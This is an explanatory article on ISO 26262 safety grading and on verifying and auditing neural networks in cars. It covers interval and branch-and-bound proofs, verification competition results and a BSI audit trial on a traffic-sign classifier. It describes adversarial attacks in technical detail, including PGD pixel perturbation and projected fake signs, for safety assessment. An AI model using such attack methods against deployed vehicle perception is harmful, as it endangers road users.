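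The second line states that, when the function finishes, it must have ordered braking if and only if there is a pedestrian and the time is under four seconds. A tool then tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract for every possible input. People still have to check that the contract expresses the right requirement. Where developers cannot put a requirement into a contract, they write it in words and rely on inspection and testing. At levels C and D, they must also support any informal argument with semi-formal notation.

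A proof can make some other methods unnecessary. ISO highly recommends keeping code simple at every level, and NVIDIA normally flags any routine whose complexity score exceeds ten. It exempts routines that it has proved, on the grounds that the proof already deals with the errors that complexity tends to cause. The exemption seems reasonable, because a proof covers every value of the time to collision in the braking line, while three tests can satisfy MC/DC for that line.

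### Documents and the people who check them

The list of documents changes much less from level to level than the list of methods. By default, each requirement in the ISO standard applies to all four ASILs. If the standard puts a level in parentheses, the requirement is only a recommendation at that level.

For software, Ansys lists the following main documents:

- a specification of the software safety requirements, and of the interface between hardware and software
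- an architectural design, with a safety analysis and an analysis of failures that could affect several parts at once
- a design for each software unit
- a verification specification, which sets out the planned checks, and a report of their results

Developers also have to maintain links between these documents so that a reviewer can trace each safety requirement to its design, code and tests. Agile methods are allowed, but ISO does not let developers use them to skip the basic documentation. Borg and colleagues also list a safety plan, a safety manager, and reviews and audits as requirements for the whole project.

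A team at ASIL A already writes most of the documents that a team at ASIL D writes. The largest increase in paperwork is probably from QM to ASIL A.

The required independence of the people checking the work rises much more steeply. Part 2 of ISO 26262, on safety management, describes two such checks. A functional safety audit examines whether the team followed the required process, and a functional safety assessment judges whether the product achieves functional safety. At ASIL A, neither is required. At B, the standard recommends both, carried out by someone who did not produce the work. At C, both are mandatory, and the person responsible must come from a different team with a different direct manager. At D, that person must come from a different department or organisation, independent of the developers' department in management, resources and authority to release the product. A separate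 department of the same carmaker qualifies, so even ASIL D does not require an outside assessor.

The hazard analysis is an exception because someone with the full independence required at ASIL D must review it, whatever levels it assigns. This makes sense, since a team that wrongly rated a hazard as ASIL A would otherwise also avoid the assessment most likely to catch the mistake.

### Hardware has numbers, software has methods

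Electronic parts fail at random. They wear out, or a stray particle flips a bit in memory. Engineers know roughly how often this happens for each type of part, so they can add up the rates and compare the total with a target. Part 5 of ISO 26262 offers targets for the rate at which random hardware failures may violate a safety goal:

| ASIL | Target per hour of operation |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | Under 10⁻⁷ (recommended only) |
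| C | Under 10⁻⁷ |
| D | Under 10⁻⁸ |

A rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour is one failure in 100 million hours. If a million cars each drive 400 hours a year, that is 400 million hours, so a design exactly at the ASIL D limit would have about four such failures a year across the fleet, and one at the limit for B and C would have about 40.

A second set of targets limits faults that violate the safety goal directly, with no mechanism to catch them. These may account for at most 1% of the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware at level D, 3% at C and 10% at B.

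Software has no equivalent targets. *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods*, a guide from the consultancy Model Engineering Solutions, assigns quantitative analysis mainly to hardware and describes qualitative analysis as particularly suitable for software. Software doesn't wear out. A mistyped OR is in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the wrong combination of inputs occurs. How often that happens depends on the roads and the driver, and parts catalogues don't list such rates.

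ISO 26262 therefore grades software by method alone. This follows what Salay and Czarnecki call the safety assurance principle, the idea that if developers work with enough rigour, the remaining risk from software failures becomes acceptable. They point out that the principle doesn't focus on measuring error rates. A team can complete everything that ASIL D requires of its software without ever estimating how often the software will fail. Whether more rigour lowers the risk by the right amount is a separate dispute.

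The standard's hardware and software requirements are hard to combine in a braking system. An engineer can state that the processor will cause unwanted braking less than once in 100 million hours, but can only list the checks the team carried out on the program it runs.

### One braking requirement at A and at D

Take a requirement from the pedestrian brake:

> The brake logic shall request braking only if the detector marks a pedestrian and the time to collision is under four seconds.

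Unwanted full braking can be rated ASIL D in a car driven on motorways. In a slow delivery vehicle that brakes gently, the injuries might be light (S1), the situation common (E4) and the event normally controllable (C2). These ratings add up to 7, which gives ASIL A. The table below lists the software methods that ISO highly recommends.

| Step | At ASIL A | At ASIL D |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the design | Plain text and informal sketches | Plain text and a semi-formal model |
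| Check the architecture | Walk-through | Inspection, simulation, a prototype, and analysis of control flow, data flow and scheduling |
| Write the code | 4 of 10 design and coding principles | All 10 |
| Check the code | Walk-through, static analysis, tests of requirements and interfaces | Inspection in place of the walk-through, the same analysis and tests, and six further methods |
| Choose the tests | From the requirement | Also from classes of similar inputs and from boundary values |
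| Measure coverage | Statement (at least one test) | Branch and MC/DC (at least three tests) |
| Trust a code generator whose output nobody checks | A good record in use, or an evaluation of how its makers developed it | Validation of the tool, or development to a safety standard |
| Assess functional safety | Not required | By another department or organisation |
| Limit random hardware failures | No target | Under 10⁻⁸ per hour |

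The four principles at level A are a single entry and exit for each routine, a starting value for every variable, no reuse of variable names, and no unconditional jumps. The principles added by level D include a ban on recursion (routines that call themselves) and a requirement to justify each variable that the whole program can change.

For this requirement, testing boundary values means trying times just under, at and just over four seconds, as well as impossible ones such as a negative time. Fault injection, one of the six further methods for checking code, means damaging the program on purpose. For example, a tester might overwrite the stored time to collision while the program runs and see whether the car brakes.

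Static analysis, in which a tool searches the code for known kinds of mistake without running it, is rated ++ at both levels, as are tests based on the requirement. So even the ASIL A team would probably test a distant pedestrian and catch the mistyped OR. The extra work at ASIL D matters more for errors nobody thought to look for, such as a time value that another part of the program corrupts.

Both teams may write the same line of code, but the ASIL D team has far more evidence that the line is right, and an independent opinion on that evidence. If engineers split the ASIL D requirement between two independent elements at ASIL B, the software in each element follows the B column, where design simulation and MC/DC are marked only +.

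### The third edition

All these marks date from 2018, and ISO is revising them. It began work on a new Part 6 in October 2024 and had formally designated the current one for revision by December 2025.

The new edition is still at an early stage. ISO lists a second working draft of Part 1, the vocabulary, as having reached stage 20.60 (close of comment period) on 3 March 2026. Part 7, on production and operation, has also reached a second working draft. Part 3, which contains the hazard analysis, is due to change its title from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level".

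Before a working draft can become a standard, the technical committee must reach consensus on a committee draft (ISO, 2026). At least 75% of the national bodies that vote must then approve a draft international standard, and later a final draft. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the safety-certification company UL expected publication sometime in 2027 and included updates for AI among the topics that the standard needs to cover. Publication in 2027 looks optimistic because the drafts still had all these steps ahead of them in March 2026.

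## Which of these demands can a neural network meet?

If a carmaker treats a neural network as a unit of software, all of Part 6 of ISO 26262 applies to it. Salay and Czarnecki checked whether each requirement in the first edition of Part 6 still makes sense for a trained model. They found two main obstacles. A network that learns from examples has no complete specification, and people cannot read its weights the way they read code.

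### Counting the methods that survive

To measure the damage, they calculated what share of ISO's recommended methods developers can still use, with highly recommended methods counting double:

> S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Here a is the ASIL, and the sums run over all methods m of one type, either verification or testing. R(m, a) is 2 if ISO marks the method ++ at that level, 1 for +, and 0 for o. C(m) is 1 if developers can still use the method and 0 if they can't.

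This example covers four ways of checking a design, with their marks from the 2018 edition. If the network has a specification but nobody can read its weights, walk-throughs and inspections fail. We also treat formal verification as unusable here, because Salay and Czarnecki note that someone has to understand the model to interpret the results.

| Method | Usable? | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
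|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through | No | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspection | No | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Simulation | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Formal verification | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 2/5 = 0.40 |

The score hardly changes between A and C. Inspection replaces the walk-through at higher levels, but the network loses both, so the swap makes no difference. The score is also a ratio. If ISO raised every mark from + to ++, the top and bottom of the fraction would both double. On the full lists, marks probably rise about equally for the methods that survive and the ones that don't, because Salay and Czarnecki found a standard deviation across the four ASILs of only 0.03 or less. They therefore reported averages:

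| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but an unreadable model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Without a specification, developers cannot use about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods, because they have nothing to check the network against. They can still do some review if the model is readable, since a reviewer can spot bad logic in a pedestrian classifier without a specification. An unreadable model rules out about three quarters of the verification methods but almost none of the testing methods, which require only inputs and the correct answers.

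A pedestrian-detection network has neither a complete specification nor interpretable weights. The table has no row for this case, but lacking both can't leave more methods usable than lacking one. So at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods can be used.

Even if the share stays steady, the number of unmet recommendations can grow, because ISO recommends more methods at higher levels. In 2017, Salay and colleagues examined 34 methods for individual software units, including coding rules that the later score leaves out. About 40% did not apply to machine learning, and most of the highly recommended methods that did apply were at the lower ASILs. The coding rules probably explain much of this, because ISO highly recommends more of them as the level rises, and rules about variable names or jumps do not apply to a list of weights.

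The scores measure whether developers can use a method, not whether it finds anything. The 0.97 for testing looks high. In their own line-by-line review, Salay and Czarnecki reject one test method outright (comparing a model with the code generated from it) and find that all three measures of code coverage need substitutes. One possible substitute is neuron coverage, which measures how many of a network's neurons the tests activate.

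A neural network may still comply even if half the methods don't apply to it, because ISO lets teams choose among alternatives and justify replacements. Borg and colleagues point out that the standard already exempts model-based development from some of its requirements.

### Replacement requirements for data, training and testing

Salay and Czarnecki propose keeping the standard's reasoning and rewriting the parts that don't fit. Their first condition is that developers may use machine learning only if they cannot completely specify the requirement. This allows it for "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" but not for "Detect obstacles within 10 metres", because ordinary software can do that with radar and lidar. Since pedestrians are obstacles, a car that only has to avoid collisions could use the obstacle requirement, although it might then brake for an empty cardboard box.

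For functions that pass the gate, they propose the following requirements:

| Area | What developers would have to do |
|---|---|
| Specification | Write the strongest partial specification they can, and a separate specification for the data |
| Data | Cover the range of possible inputs, with more examples of high-risk ones; check the data against its specification; estimate the remaining uncertainty |
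| Model | Choose the most readable type of model that can do the job, or justify another choice |
| Features | Show that whatever the model relies on is causally related to the answer |
| Training | Look for overfitting and for differences between training and real use, and make training favour safer models |
| Testing | Decide how to split the data; assess every failure; check that each test passed or failed for the right reason |

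The rule on features excludes shortcuts such as detecting pedestrians by the average brightness of an image, which might correlate with their presence in a particular dataset. A typical training problem is that the camera points in a slightly different direction on the finished car than on the car used to collect the images.

The testing requirements are hard for a neural network to meet because trained networks usually fail some of their tests. Salay and Czarnecki read ISO as treating every failure on a known input as serious, at every ASIL, because a programmer can fix the error when ordinary software fails a test. SMIRK's specification allows for some failures. Salay and Czarnecki say the acceptable error rate should depend on the ASIL but give no figures.

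They also don't give their new requirements marks from o to ++, which is a large gap in a scheme meant to grade effort by danger. A developer learns what kinds of evidence a network needs, but not how much more of it ASIL D should require than ASIL A.

### Can formal notation describe a pedestrian?

Developers can easily describe the network itself in formal notation, but it is difficult to specify what the network is supposed to do. The network's layers are mathematical operations, and its loss function, which measures the error that training is meant to reduce, is a formula. Salay and Czarnecki found that machine-learning developers already use natural language, informal sketches, semi-formal diagrams and formal notation.

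Suppose we define a pedestrian as anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing up. Whatever fits this definition is very likely a pedestrian, but it excludes someone in a wheelchair, someone with one arm and someone whose head is hidden behind a sign. Defining a pedestrian as anything "less than 8 feet tall" is too broad, because it includes every dustbin as well as practically every pedestrian.

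Translating the description into logic doesn't help much, because "leg" and "torso" have no definition in terms of pixels either. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They cite psychological evidence that rules capture human categories only partially and that people also need examples.

Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues reach the same conclusion in *Tests and Audit Requirements*. Their report comes from PRISSMA, a French project, completed in April 2024, on assessing AI in automated road transport. They add that people can disagree about whether someone in a wheelchair counts as a pedestrian. Narrowing the definition could make it formal, but they warn that this could harm the system's performance.

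A partial specification is more realistic. It leaves "pedestrian" undefined but states something that must be true of every input and output. Salay and Czarnecki describe several kinds:

- **Limits on the answer.** The network must not label anything taller than 8 feet as a pedestrian.
- **Invariants**, which are changes that must not affect the answer, such as snow, dimmer light or moving the scene one pixel to the right. Formally, F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I, where F is the network and g is the change.
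- **Equivariants**, which are changes that must affect the answer in a matching way. If the whole scene moves ten pixels to the right, the box around the pedestrian should move with it.
- **Context.** A "pedestrian" in a shop window may be a mannequin.
- **Statistics.** The heights of detected pedestrians should fit a known distribution. This can't expose a single wrong detection, but it can show that something is wrong with a large batch.

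Developers can use these rules to generate training data, guide training or check the network while the car is driving. In one of Salay and Czarnecki's designs, when the network's confidence is low, a simple program treats any object under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. This is crude, but it reduces the risk of missing a pedestrian, though it may not reduce other risks.

Formal verification of image networks has concentrated on an invariant called local robustness, which requires that small changes to one particular image leave the answer the same:

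> ∀x′: [|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i] → F(x′) = F(x)

Here x is an image, xᵢ is one of the numbers that make it up, and ε is the largest change allowed to any of them. The formula doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian, because a person labels one image and the formula extends that label to every nearly identical image.

### A proof with intervals

Testing cannot prove this formula because there are too many images to try. A small colour image of 52 by 52 pixels consists of 8,112 numbers. If each can stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, the number of possible images has more than 3,800 digits.

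Interval bound propagation checks all allowed inputs at once. As Régnier and colleagues describe it, developers write the allowed inputs as intervals, run the network's calculations on those intervals instead of on single numbers, and check whether every possible output is acceptable.

Consider a tiny network that looks at two pixels, with brightness x₁ and x₂:

> h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
> h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
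> y = h₁ − h₂ − 0.7

ReLU (rectified linear unit) turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The network reports a pedestrian if y is above zero. Suppose the original image has x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5.

| Quantity | Original image | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1.1 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.3 |
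| x₁ − x₂ | 0.1 | 0.0 to 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| h₁ | 1.1 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| h₂ | 0.1 | 0.0 to 0.2 | 0.0 to 0.3 |
| y | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.6 |

The lowest possible y is the lowest h₁ minus the highest h₂ minus 0.7. With ε = 0.05, this is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.7 = 0.1. Because the result is above zero, it proves that the network reports a pedestrian for every image in the set.

With ε = 0.1, the lower limit is −0.1, so the method can't prove anything, but it hasn't found a real failure either. To reach −0.1, x₁ would have to be 0.5 in the first line of the network and 0.7 in the second, which is impossible because both lines use the same pixel. The interval calculation ignores this. In a deep network, such overestimates build up from layer to layer, until the limits may be too wide to be useful. More elaborate shapes, such as zonotopes, preserve some of the relationships between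 the numbers and give tighter limits, but take more computing time.

### Splitting the problem into cases

A more exact method considers what each ReLU does. With ε = 0.1, the input to the first ReLU is always positive, so that ReLU has no effect. The second one leaves two cases:

- If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the formula for y simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.7. Since x₂ is at least 0.4, y is at least 0.1.
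- If x₁ is less than x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂ − 0.7. Since x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.9, y is at least 0.2.

Both results are above zero, so the property holds after all. It fails with ε = 0.2, because the pixel values x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3 are then within the limits and give y = 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.1. Developers can add such a counterexample to their tests and try to work out what went wrong.

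Several kinds of solver automate this reasoning. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers combine logic with arithmetic, and mixed-integer programming represents each ReLU's two options as a choice between 0 and 1. Régnier and colleagues point out that n ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases, so 30 can produce more than a billion. Reluplex, a solver from 2017, and its successor Marabou avoid many of these case splits.

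The most successful tools now use branch and bound, which combines solvers' case splits with the bounds from the previous method. They compute bounds for the whole problem, split a ReLU only if those bounds are too loose, and compute new bounds for each half. When the bounds settle one half, the tool can discard it along with all the cases inside it.

No known method can verify every neural network quickly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that turns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, into a small ReLU network that can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. A tool that could quickly verify every network could therefore also quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle, which makes verification NP-hard. But NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, and it doesn't establish that even those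 require exponential time. The networks in cars may be considerably easier to verify.

### How far the tools have come

At the end of PRISSMA, Régnier and colleagues considered scale an unsolved problem. The tools could not scale to deep networks and high-resolution images, and most could not handle transformers (the design behind large language models, also used for images) or deep object detectors. Researchers had mostly studied local robustness or small academic problems, and Régnier and colleagues expected automated vehicles to need other kinds of properties.

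Results from the yearly verification competition help show what has changed. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, with 3,618 separate problems. The winner, a branch-and-bound tool called α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample.

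These are its results on some of the benchmarks most relevant to cars:

| Benchmark | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small object detector | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 34 | 16 | 0 |

Some properties have been proved for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, so size alone no longer prevents a proof. The problems involved changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image.

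The object detector is the closest of these to a pedestrian detector. It is a cut-down version of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, and works on images of 52 by 52 pixels, while a high-definition camera image has over 750 times as many pixels. The property requires at least one box to keep detecting the same object when the image changes slightly. A proof therefore rules out one kind of missed pedestrian, but the network could still add boxes where there is nobody. These could cause unwanted braking, which can have a higher ASIL than a missed pedestrian.

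α,β-CROWN proved none of the 45 properties for the three traffic-sign networks. It found counterexamples to 36 and left the other nine undecided. The networks restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1 to save energy. The most accurate one recognises 96% of German signs, but even the most robust one failed at least six of its 15 properties. A carmaker can't tell from these counterexamples how often a camera would produce such images on the road.

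The tools now handle some transformers, though only very small ones that classify about 60% of their test images correctly. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the overall winner. This result needs some caution because the benchmark's designers had removed images for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose a tool that "proves" false properties.

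Networks that take a few physical measurements as inputs are easier to verify than networks that use camera images. ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, uses networks with 300 neurons and five inputs. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes each. With so few inputs, engineers can also write requirements in physical terms, such as what the aircraft should do when another is close. In a car, control functions such as cruise control are therefore easier to specify and verify than perception.

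Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this may reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues include results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One network trained to tolerate changes of two brightness steps classified 84% of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the answer robust for 66%. With training for eight steps, these figures dropped to 57% and 35%. Stronger guarantees about small changes would not justify using a pedestrian detector that missed more people in unaltered images.

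### Can the proofs be trusted?

Verification tools have bugs. In the 2026 competition's main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such failure, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built with an AI coding assistant over two months, had none. A carmaker that relied on such a tool for a safety case would need evidence that the tool itself is reliable, much as it does for a code generator whose output nobody checks.

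Many tools' proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a proof about the mathematical network may not hold for the chip in the car when an output is close to the required limit. On the cruise-control benchmark, which has 50 properties, α,β-CROWN proved 34, while Vibecheck and another tool, PyRAT, each refuted 17. At least one property was therefore both proved and refuted, yet none of the three tools received a penalty. This is probably because the competition accepts counterexamples that miss the required output by up to 0.0001 but doesn't treat them as disproof of another tool's result.

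Requiring the tools to output proofs that another program can check would help with bugs, and Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Carmakers also face a more practical obstacle, because formal methods usually need full access to the model and sometimes to its training data, according to Régnier and colleagues. A supplier may not want to share either, so the customer and supplier would have to settle this in their development agreement.

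Any proof also stops applying when developers retrain the network. Salay and colleagues noted in 2017 that training can produce a different network each time, even from the same data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines how much provable robustness differs between networks whose training started from different random numbers. A carmaker that retrains its pedestrian detector may therefore find the new network harder to verify than the old one.

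### Proofs about steering and about reasons

Some researchers verify what the car does, which avoids the problem of defining a pedestrian. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) applies proof to end-to-end steering under driving conditions that nobody has tested. A steering angle is a number, so a requirement can limit it directly. An engineer could require, for example, that the angle change by no more than two degrees as the light fades from one tested level to another.

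End-to-end networks also fit badly into ISO 26262 because the standard expects developers to divide software into units, then specify and test each one. Salay and colleagues argue that an end-to-end network has no such units. Even if researchers found parts with recognisable functions inside it, retraining could rearrange them. They recommend that the standard not encourage end-to-end use of machine learning. This is reasonable for a standard that depends heavily on checking units, though a proof about the whole network's steering would provide evidence that doesn't depend on them.

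Verification may also help with the requirement to check that a network passed a test for the right reason. Salay and Czarnecki distinguish explanations of what the network actually computed from justifications that merely sound sensible to people, and accept only the first as evidence. A formal explanation can meet that standard. It identifies a part of the image that fixes the network's answer however the rest of the image changes within set limits, and a verification tool proves this. *FAME* (2026) is a recent example of work on such explanations. If the part that fixes the answer "pedestrian" is a zebra crossing, the developers know that the network passed the test for the wrong reason.

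ISO 26262 does not require any of these proofs, even at ASIL D. A team that uses formal verification on a camera network can prove that the network's output stays the same for images very close to the ones the team has checked. The team still needs statistical evidence to find out how often the network misses pedestrians in new images.

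## What does a four-level scheme for AI look like in practice?

In 2022, the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) ran a project with the car-parts supplier ZF and the IT security tester TÜV Informationstechnik. They wrote 50 requirements for AI in vehicles and gave each one a mark at every level from ASIL A to ASIL D. Salay and Czarnecki also wrote requirements for machine learning but did not grade them by ASIL. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff et al., 2023) describes the scheme and reports a trial of three of the requirements on a network that reads traffic signs.

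BSI wanted industrial partners because the behaviour of these systems depends on how software, sensors and the physical surroundings interact. In *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars*, Hammerschmidt quotes BSI department head Silke Bargstädt-Franke as saying that testing standards for these systems "cannot be developed on paper".

### From existing tests to AI requirements

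Some of the 50 requirements are reworded from the parts of car safety and security standards that matter for AI, and the rest are new. Together they cover performance, robustness, explainability, external monitoring and documentation, from development to use on the road, but leave out fairness and privacy.

Requirement 7 replaces several of ISO's test methods with one sentence: "The performance shall be compliant to the allowed worst-case error." *Towards Secure AI Systems* (von Twickel, 2023) lists the original methods, which include fault injection, stress tests, interference resistance tests, tests based on field experience, and error guessing, in which experts test for mistakes they think likely. The worst case can be natural, such as bad weather or poor light, or it can be an attack. The new requirement fits a neural network better but gives a tester much less guidance. Someone first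 has to decide what "performance" means, which worst case to use and how much error to allow.

Requirement 33 comes from back-to-back testing, which compares a model with the code generated from it. Salay and Czarnecki rejected this method for machine learning, but the German team kept its purpose of checking that the finished product matches the designers' intent. Developers must explain the network's decisions so that someone can compare them with the intended reasoning. Under Requirement 30, which is new, the training, test and evaluation data must be independent of each other.

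Each requirement applies either to the whole system or to the AI subsystem. The distinction matters because a network can work correctly and still cause the car to act wrongly. BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* describes attackers projecting traffic signs onto buildings. Even if the network reads the projected sign correctly, the car may respond to a sign that isn't there. Engineers have to look for this problem in the whole system, for example by checking whether the system takes the sign's surroundings into account.

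The team also noted how an auditor would check each requirement. In a metric-based check, the auditor runs a test and compares the result with a limit. In an evidence-based check, the auditor examines documents, code and data.

| | Requirement 7 | Requirement 30 | Requirement 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Worst-case error | Independent datasets | Explained decisions |
| Applies to | Whole system | AI subsystem | AI subsystem |
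| Marks at A, B, C, D | ++, ++, ++, ++ | ++, ++, ++, ++ | ++, ++, ++, ++ |
| Type of check | Metric-based | Evidence-based | Both |
| Testability | High | High | Medium |
| Applying it to a new function | Complex | Simple | Complex |
| Detail to add for each function | Major | Minor | Minor |

### What do the marks require?

An auditor using the scheme starts with the function's ASIL and selects requirements by their marks at that level. For their trial, Alagarswamy and colleagues chose from the requirements marked ++, a mark they take to mean that developers need to implement the requirement. Their reading is stricter than ISO 26262, where many ++ methods are alternatives and a team may justify using others.

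They also define o as "not recommended", whereas in ISO 26262 it means no recommendation for or against. A developer who followed their definition might drop a useful check at ASIL A, believing that the standard advised against it.

The three requirements in the table are rated ++ at every level, so a sign reader at ASIL A and a pedestrian brake at ASIL D would have to meet the same three demands. Any difference between the levels has to come from the other 47 requirements, which are in the project report, BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022). The three are a poor guide to the rest because the team chose requirements that apply to most AI systems and already have the top mark, ++, at ASIL A.

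The scheme drops some of ISO's grading. ISO's software tables rate fault injection and back-to-back testing ++ at ASIL D but not at ASIL A. The scheme's requirements 7 and 33, which are partly based on those methods, are rated ++ at every level.

This is easy to defend for Requirement 30. If the test images overlap with the training images, the network's score will be too high, and a misleading score is no more useful at ASIL A than at ASIL D. A lower score may be acceptable for a low-risk function, but its developers still need to measure it accurately.

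If the same requirements apply at every level, the levels can differ only in their numbers, such as how much error the network may make and how many conditions the team must test. Alagarswamy and colleagues leave these numbers to domain experts, who must justify them for each function. The paper gives no limits that get stricter from ASIL A to ASIL D, so two carmakers could both meet Requirement 7 at ASIL D with very different error rates.

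A fixed limit for each level might not be the right approach either. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends that standards define what must support a robustness claim, including minimum evidence, auditor competence and rules for reassessment, instead of prescribing one test, metric or threshold. Such a standard could still grade by ASIL. For instance, it could require more test conditions and a more independent auditor at ASIL D, and let each team propose and defend its own error limit.

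### Choosing a function to audit

The scheme's only names for its levels are ASIL A to D. Alagarswamy and colleagues separately rated the safety relevance of ten driving functions as "high", "medium", "low" or "none" to choose one for the trial, and rated seven of them "high". These ratings only compare the ten functions with each other, and the team did not map them to ASILs.

The team also rated each function's complexity, how easily someone could attack its AI component, the resources needed to build an example, and how well the results would carry over to other functions. It ruled out driver monitoring, behaviour prediction and route planning because attacks on their AI components seemed unrealistic. Four others, including collision avoidance, needed large models and had too few suitable datasets. That left three:

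| Function | Safety relevance | Complexity | Attack | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | High | Medium | Simple | Medium |
| Road user detection | High | Complex | Medium | Medium |
| Traffic sign assistant | Low | Simple | Simple | Low |

The team chose the traffic sign assistant because it was simple, which would let them test more requirements with the resources they had. This was a sensible place to start, but the trial of a safety-graded scheme therefore used one of the least safety-relevant functions on the list. The functions the team ruled out included collision avoidance, which covers emergency braking for pedestrians.

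Alagarswamy and colleagues assumed that another system might use the sign assistant's output to regulate the car's speed within a certain range, and that the function might then be rated ASIL A. A higher rating would not have changed the trial, because the three requirements have the same marks at every level.

### The audit and its results

The network was a ResNet-18, a widely used design for image classification. The team trained it on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of photographs of 43 kinds of sign. The network scored over 99% on ordinary images.

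For each requirement, the team chose any parameters it needed, described the procedure and gave a verdict of pass or fail.

| Check | Condition for a pass | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement 7, heavy rain | More than 90% correct | 2,031 of 2,580 (79%) | Fail |
| Requirement 7, attack | More than 90% correct | 552 of 2,580 (21%) | Fail |
| Requirement 30 | Independent datasets | Three separate datasets | Pass |
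| Requirement 33 | Decisions depend on the sign's figure, colour or shape | Strongest influence at the centre of the image | Pass |

The 90% limit was only an example. The team reasoned that heavy rain is common in Germany and that an assistance system with 90% accuracy would still be reliable enough.

### Rain

When the team used software to add heavy rain to clear-weather photographs, errors rose from under 1% to 21%. Chance cannot explain the failure, because the sampling error on 2,580 images is less than two percentage points either way. But the team had trained the network without augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images, such as rainy ones), so the result doesn't indicate how well the sign readers in production cars cope with rain. Experts would also have to judge whether the simulated drops resemble real ones.

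A pass would have been harder to interpret. The test set probably contained 60 images of each of the 43 kinds of sign, since 2,580 is exactly 43 times 60. If so, the network could have misread every image of four signs, including the stop sign, and still passed with 2,340 correct answers, or 90.7%. A separate limit for each sign would prevent this, as would a rule that counts dangerous errors more heavily, such as reading 30 as 80.

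Requirement 7 also applies to the whole system, but the team tested only the classifier, on images that someone had already cropped around the sign. A real assistant first has to find the sign, which may be harder in rain. It also sees most signs several times as the car approaches, so it could take a majority vote. If each image has a probability p = 0.787 of being right, q = 0.213 of being wrong, and the errors are independent, then at least three of five images are right with probability

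> p⁵ + 5p⁴q + 10p³q² ≈ 0.93

The same classifier would then pass. The real gain would probably be smaller, because whatever makes a sign hard to read in one image is likely to affect the next. The 79% applies only to the classifier, and the complete assistant's accuracy could be higher or lower.

### An attack on the pixels

For the second version of Requirement 7, the team used projected gradient descent (PGD). Training changes a network's weights to reduce its error. PGD leaves the weights alone and changes the pixels to increase the error. In its usual form, each step is

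> x ← P[x + α · sign(∇ₓL)]

Here x is the image, L is the error, and ∇ₓL measures how the error changes with each pixel. The attack moves every pixel a small distance α in the direction that increases the error. P then reduces any change that exceeds a fixed limit, and the attack repeats both steps.

The two-pixel pedestrian detector from the discussion of formal proofs is a simple example. It reports a pedestrian when its output is above zero. For the original image (x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = 0.5), the output is 2x₂ − 0.7 = 0.3. PGD would darken the second pixel in steps of 0.1, lowering the output to 0.1 and then to −0.1, at which point the detector no longer reports a pedestrian.

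The sign classifier's accuracy fell to 21% with a budget of 0.3. Alagarswamy and colleagues don't state the units or how they measured the size of a change. Both affect how strong the attack was, and an auditor would need them to repeat the test. If 0.3 means each pixel could move by 30% of the full brightness range, this is far more than the few brightness steps researchers often use in formal verification.

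PGD is better at showing that a network is vulnerable than at showing that it is safe, because a successful attack is a counterexample, while a failed one doesn't rule out that a different attack would work. PGD also needs direct control of the pixels. Alagarswamy and colleagues consider physical attacks, such as altering the sign, a greater threat on the road and think testing against them matters more.

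### Independent data and heat maps

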